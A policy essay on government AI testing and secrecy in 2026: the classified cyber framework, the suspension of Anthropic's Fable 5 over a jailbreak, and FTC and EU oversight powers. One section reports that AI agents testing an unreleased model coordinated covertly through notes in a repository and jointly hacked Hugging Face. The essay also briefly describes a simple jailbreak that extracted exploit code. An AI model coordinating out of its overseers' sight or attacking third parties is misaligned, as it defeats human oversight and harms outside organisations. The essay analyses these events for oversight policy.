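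Supporters of a narrow remit can reply that other parts of government deal with these harms. In October 2026, New York banned chatbot operators from offering twelve kinds of unsafe features to minors, or to users whose age they haven't checked. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

This reply is partly right. A security agency would be a strange choice to test how a chatbot talks to an unhappy child, and a health or consumer regulator would probably do it better. But banning features doesn't replace testing. Someone still has to hold hundreds of simulated conversations with each new version to learn how it responds, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. OpenAI's overly flattering update of April 2025 reached the public partly because the company had no specific test for flattery. A public tester with a wider remit could have built such a test.

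The EU's code may also be a poor fit for chatbots that fail individual vulnerable users, because it describes harmful manipulation mainly as something that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. The general duty to consider public health fits better but leaves more to the developer's judgment.

### A model that deceives its developer

National-security testing usually measures how much a model would help an outside enemy, such as a terrorist or a foreign spy. That framing leaves out a model that lies to the company that built it. A deceptive model with mediocre hacking skills wouldn't count as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409.

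The Hugging Face hack shows what such a test could miss. The attack grew out of behavior that began in early May 2026, when agents testing an unreleased OpenAI model were struggling with security tasks. Nolan reports that they started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which gradually became a message board where they shared partial attacks and divided up work. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy.

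A test of hacking ability might well have shown that these agents could break into Hugging Face, but not that they would organise themselves to do it. Timing is also a problem, because the notes appeared during internal testing, while companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints.

The American system might help by limiting how a company uses an unreleased model internally. Axios reported that while the government had a model, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan thinks "employees" may mean the developer's own staff. If so, this would be a rare government limit on internal use, though it would last at most 30 days and apply only if the company volunteered.

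Britain's institute has kept testing models for cheating and sabotage under its new name, which suggests that this omission comes more from a narrow reading of "security" than from the word itself.

### A model that finds software flaws

The national-security framing works best for a model that finds flaws in software, since the danger is severe and testers can measure it fairly well. It is harder to decide who hears about the flaws and who gets to use the model to look for them.

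In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws and coordinates repairs. Protect Democracy says that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners with early access to powerful models. Banks and power companies often run software that volunteers maintain, so protecting only large organisations could leave those organisations exposed through code they didn't write.

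The NSA may also have mixed motives, because its spies can use an unfixed flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a more clearly defensive role, but the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That may leave it less able to argue for fixing flaws than the other agencies in charge of the classified test, even though it has the strongest reason to do so.

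Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The exclusion is understandable for foreign models, since a 30-day review before release would be hard to arrange with an uncooperative Chinese developer. It makes less sense for an American company willing to submit its model, and Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them. The US center can still test open models itself, as it did with Kimi K3.

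### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the US center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the executive order, and the center would keep testing models and sharing results within government. The pause came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

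Cairncross works at the White House, while the center belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the center, which likely explains this odd chain of command. Some officials also complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The halt may therefore have had as much to do with a turf dispute as with keeping secrets from attackers.

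In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His criticism is useful because he accepts the national-security purpose and still thinks secrecy works against it.

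The center still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to ABC News, more than three months after the White House said it had finished the testing framework. The only known exception was July's assessment of Kimi K3, so the public was getting the government's opinion of a Chinese model but not of the American models that most Americans use. Even if every published result is accurate, listing flaws in Chinese models and publishing nothing about American ones can mislead readers into thinking that the American models have no flaws.

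### Seven unpublished pages

Executive Order 14409 made the cyber benchmark classified but did not do the same for the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies and the government deal with each other. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft.

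The administration finished the framework by 1 August. A White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials also wouldn't say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

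Smaller companies complained that their biggest competitors had read the rules and they hadn't. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, but doesn't clearly define either term. A startup therefore can't tell whether the framework will cover its next model. Developers of open models might gain from being left out because they would face less paperwork, but some fear that customers will prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval.

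The White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. Those talks would help the companies involved, but not one that hasn't been founded yet. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group.

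Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the whole system. It sued on 1 September. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government first responded with 132 pages on which officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

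On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, which ran to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny lists what they were:

- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

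The government withheld the framework partly under a national-security exemption and warned of "grave damage" if it were released. That exemption applies only to classified information, but the White House said in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national-security purposes. If most partners are chosen from such lists, buying from the right AI company may be the main way to get early protection. There is a decent argument for hiding the names, since thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a dangerous model to work out where to steal it. But the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming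 any of them.

### Who loses what

Secrecy keeps independent testers from building on the government's work or finding its errors. Protect Democracy points out that outside testers can't tell whether the framework tests for the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face hack. They may spend months duplicating a government test, or skip a danger because they wrongly assume that the NSA is testing for it. Secrecy also hurts the government's testers, because outsiders often find mistakes in published tests.

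Customers don't get information they would pay for. A hospital choosing between two models can't see how each did on the same government test, so it has to rely on the companies' own system cards. It also can't find out whether its software supplier has early access to a model that could reveal flaws in the hospital's systems.

Legislators have to vote on programs they know little about. GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. A senior official said the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, but the administration had described the project in little more than a short press release. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency,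 where people can see and question it.

The worst loss for the public may be the ability to check for favoritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns that the administration has used its regulatory powers to reward some companies and punish others. The worry has some basis, since earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". If officials later asked for extra tests of an Anthropic model under secret criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the request was reasonable.

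Secrecy hurts the large developers least. They know the rules and may receive the government's findings, and they won't lose customers over a bad result that nobody else hears about. OpenAI, which had access to the drafts, still said before the August meeting that it wanted a framework with defined criteria and timelines.

### The AI Now critique

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to the secrecy and to how companies and governments have come to define safety. In the institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim argues that if companies were building harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". The government publishes neither the framework nor its evaluations, so the public can't judge whether the tests are good or relevant to the dangers people face.

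Engineers have spent decades developing limits on how much risk a nuclear plant or weapons system may pose, and methods for showing that it stays within them. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced those limits and methods with vaguer ideas of their own, using fears of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower standards. They think this could leave the military relying on AI that doesn't meet the standards for its other critical equipment, which would make the country less secure.

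The point about military use is strong, because testing whether a model could help an enemy build a weapon doesn't show whether a general can trust it to analyse satellite images. But the Hugging Face hack makes it harder to call loss of control speculative. Traditional safety engineering may also be difficult to apply to a model that can do thousands of different things, because engineers normally start by listing how a system will be used and how it can fail.

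### What attackers could learn

Defenders of secrecy reply that attackers also read reports. Even a detailed score could tell a criminal which model to try. Keeping thresholds secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune its model to score just below them.

These are good reasons to hide some things, but they don't justify the whole halt. It's hard to see how an attacker would use a definition of "state-of-the-art" or an explanation of the framework's legal basis. OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face hack about six weeks after it happened, the same day METR and Redwood published their own analysis. If a company can describe how its models broke into another company's servers, the government can probably publish a summary of a routine test.

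Another defence is that developers can still receive the findings and fix the flaws. For a newly discovered jailbreak, telling the developer matters more than publication, because the developer can block it. But the executive order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate", and Budd reads it as leaving that decision to the NSA's director. A private warning also gives the developer less reason to act quickly than a public one would, because much of a spot check's deterrent effect comes from public exposure.

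NIST still runs some testing publicly. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program that lets researchers test models in an isolated environment, according to Kelley. NIST (2026) says the program will supply common data, measurements and scoring. The design is sound, and much of it would suit tests of frontier models. But the first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE doesn't replace the center's reports on whether a model can hack a bank or help make a nerve agent.

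The agency has also kept publishing methods. In August it released a draft guide to designing AI evaluations and invited comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital could use the guide to help build its own tests, but couldn't learn from it what the government found when it tested the model the hospital is about to buy.

Delaying publication would address most of the security concerns. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The center could do the same with jailbreaks, and permanently withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon. It could publish the rest when the model is released: which model it tested, for how long, with what access, for which dangers, and roughly how the model did.

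## Whether test results affect decisions

Published summaries would show what government testers had found, but not whether anyone acted on it. In the best-documented case, the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, three days after their release. The evidence that alarmed officials came from Amazon, and the government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision.

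### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer so that its users could look for flaws in their own software.

The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, the UK institute, private groups and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

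Two days later, on a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's most advanced models. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the flaw. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

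On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours pressing Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. At about 1 p.m., by Anthropic's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei argued that the flaw was minor, and Fortune (2026) cites a report that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government permission before any foreigner in any country could use either model.

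The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Talks in Washington began that weekend and had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

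### What officials feared

Officials feared that people could use the jailbreak to get Mythos's hacking skills out of Fable. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order also stemmed partly from officials' suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

Those suspicions predated Fable. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Anthropic says nobody raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak.

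Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's report may have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted to do.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order on cyber testing that Trump had signed on 2 June (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable. The complaint is hard to assess because the order gave departments 60 days to design the testing system, and Anthropic released Fable after seven days, when there was no finished procedure to follow.

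### The evidence in Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix anything wrong with it.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If that's right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to stop an attacker from doing what Amazon had done.

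Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that many security experts who had read the report thought the government had overreacted.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best defence of the government. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version was about as dangerous as the model without them, and the government had a good reason to intervene.

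That argument is sound, but it depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A jailbreak can therefore get some blocked requests past the filters without bringing the user close to the dangerous abilities they guard, and Amazon's technique seems to have done only this.

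Officials couldn't be sure of this on Friday afternoon. They had a worrying report from a credible company and reassurance from a developer with a product to sell. A short pause while government testers checked would have been reasonable. But running the same prompts on a few older models would probably have taken hours, and it would have answered the most important question before the letter went out.

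The government also seems to have asked for something impossible. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so the same demand would have kept every rival's model off the market too.

Anthropic has since started drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

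- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or learn the technique

Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first two and fairly high on the third, since it needed only a simple request. If officials had agreed to such a system beforehand, they could have argued about the jailbreak's score instead of whether Anthropic was taking them seriously. The drawback is that the companies writing the system are the ones whose models would be judged.

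### Whose evaluation counted

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to "our evaluation" of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the US center. If he was right, the center's evaluation is the most consequential government test of an AI model so far.

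Most of the other evidence suggests that test results had little influence. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. It says these evaluations apparently had little effect on what happened. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. IAPP, summarising Politico's reporting, says Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials because they considered Amazon's findings proof enough.

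The center's own view also fits badly with Kessler's account, in which the center's testing justified the order. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler could still be partly right, because the center may have found the model's underlying abilities so alarming that even a small risk of a leak seemed too much. But Anthropic is paraphrasing the center, and outsiders can't check either version because the administration had told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

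Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included Bessent, David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick, who signed the letter. Kessler confirmed that other agencies did not formally review the decision. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Applications for export licenses normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but these letters don't have to.

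Test evidence probably mattered more in the decision to restore access. Fall led technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The center tested the filter, and the results gave officials a technical reason to restore access. However, Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, relied on a promise that Anthropic would "proactively detect and address security risks".

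Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign staff to work with the evaluators and to provide computing power for government tests.

The episode also gave companies some reason to cooperate with voluntary testing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. But those tools may not survive a lawsuit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed these powers for AI models that people use over the internet. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical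 facts.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. The administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Transformer reports that the US center again had only a minor role.

Less is known about this decision, because OpenAI's system card includes plenty of test evidence from the UK institute and private companies but no cyber result from the US center. Readers can't tell whether a US test caused the delay or whether a later one justified the approval. Delaying a model is less disruptive than recalling it, because customers don't yet depend on it.

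### The Pentagon dispute

The government is a customer of the companies it tests, and in Anthropic's case also an opponent in court. Anthropic had insisted that its Pentagon contract exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told every federal agency to stop using the company's models. The supply-chain label also barred defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic, the first American company to receive that label, challenged it in court.

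Sacks and a White House official denied that this dispute influenced the order on Fable, and there is no direct evidence that it did. But officials' explanations weren't purely technical. They told Axios that Anthropic had been dismissive and that after the shutdown it had enlisted a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough to resolve the matter, though that wouldn't make the models any harder to jailbreak.

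One way to look for bias is to compare how officials treated a similar finding about another company. In April, the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. That flaw appeared much worse than Amazon's, but the American government imposed no export controls. An administration official told Axios this was because other companies' models didn't reach the bar Mythos had set. But the gap in ability may not have been large, since GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, only slightly less often.

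This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Mythos 5 was newer than the preview version, OpenAI updated its safeguards after the British finding, and the later delay to GPT-5.6 makes a simple vendetta against Anthropic less likely. Still, a developer in Anthropic's position would find it hard to believe that only the test result mattered.

The government's use of these models makes its motives harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. An agency using the model this way has an unusually good idea of how dangerous it is, but also has a reason to keep it from everyone else, including allies and companies that want it for defence.

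### Who runs the US center

Political disputes have also affected the US center's leadership. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became its head, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Experience at a developer is a real conflict of interest, and it would have been fair to keep Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. But removing a director because the White House dislikes a former employer doesn't protect the center's independence, and it gives the next director a reason to be careful.

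Chris Fall, who took over, resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that officials confirmed the resignation on 20 July, less than three weeks after Fable's return.

While the leadership changed, officials were also competing for control of the testing. The June executive order had favored the security agencies over the center because some officials wanted those agencies to handle security matters, according to the Center for AI Safety. By then, Lutnick had invited Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios of the White House to help run the center.

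The White House's October plan would move the three senior officials from the center and have them report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. The informal reporting to the White House that ABC News described in November is particularly hard to monitor, because there may be no written record of who can change a finding or overrule a tester.

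### The argument for moving closer

There is a serious case for the move, because independent testing can't act as a check if nobody reads the reports. In June the center had people who understood the model, but officials made the decision largely without them. If a senior tester had been working in Cairncross's office that Friday, someone could have asked whether weaker models could do the same thing.

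The record of Britain's institute suggests that a testing body can be close to government and still be independent. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Yet the institute publishes findings that embarrass powerful companies, and it published a long account of its own security failure.

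The American arrangement looks riskier because the same few people would control the testers, the release of their findings and much of the decision. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that the hope for such institutions is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can set policy. Testers who saw one director leave after four days may learn to give the White House the answer it wants. Better access would be worthwhile if the center kept the final say over its findings and could publish at least a summary of them. Without those protections, the move could give testers more influence over small technical matters but make it harder for them to report bad results for a model the president wants released.

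### Advice, fines and subpoenas

Public bodies can make test results matter in different ways.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can do with a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | Nothing | Tell the developer, other agencies and the public |
| US center | Nothing | Tell the developer and other officials |
| US Commerce Department | Export licenses | Restrict foreigners' access to a model |
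| European Commission | Information and access to models | Require fixes, restrict or recall a model, and fine its developer |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Take action against unfair or deceptive practices |

The UK institute gets its influence from being useful to other public bodies. Transformer reports that it contributes to regulators' work and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting their networks. If the institute finds that a model can break into a weakly defended business, the cyber agency can warn businesses even if the developer does nothing. But the institute needs access to a model to test it, and it didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

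The EU has the clearest legal link between a test and a decision. Under Articles 91 to 93 of its AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer for refusing access, just as it can for breaking the rules. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million, more than it would save by skipping most tests.

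These powers now apply, although developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The AI Office began with the mildest power, requesting information in August. That is a sensible start for an office with few evaluators, but it doesn't show whether the Commission would restrict a popular American model based on its own tests. Such a restriction would probably start a dispute with the US government, given Lutnick's hostility to foreign AI rules.

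The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed this in mid-October and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

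The FTC doesn't test frontier models, but it can compare a company's public claims with its private results. If a company called a model's safeguards reliable in a system card, while internal emails showed that staff had repeatedly broken them, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without having to prove how dangerous the model was. A voluntary tester can't force a company to hand over those emails. However, such investigations mostly examine past conduct, and a company can usually avoid a deception case by claiming less. The agency is also exposed to political pressure, since Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

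### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the US center's existing work into law, including its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests of foreign models, and authorise a modest increase in its funding. It would also order a study of whether the center needs more authority and whether it should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department.

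The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, while Fable was still offline, according to Roll Call. It then needed votes in the full House and the Senate. It evidently hadn't become law by October, when the center took a different name from the one in the bill.

A permanent center would be harder for a hostile administration to close. But the bill probably wouldn't have saved Burns's job, because an administration can usually replace the head of an office inside a department. It wouldn't have changed the decision on Fable much either. Bullock told Transformer that the center could keep doing roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

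Congress could strengthen the bill without giving the center power to block a model. It could require the Commerce Department to get the center's written assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any decision that departs from it. In an emergency, the department could act first and get the assessment within a few days. Officials could still overrule their testers, but they couldn't later say that a decision rested on an evaluation unless that evaluation existed and supported it.
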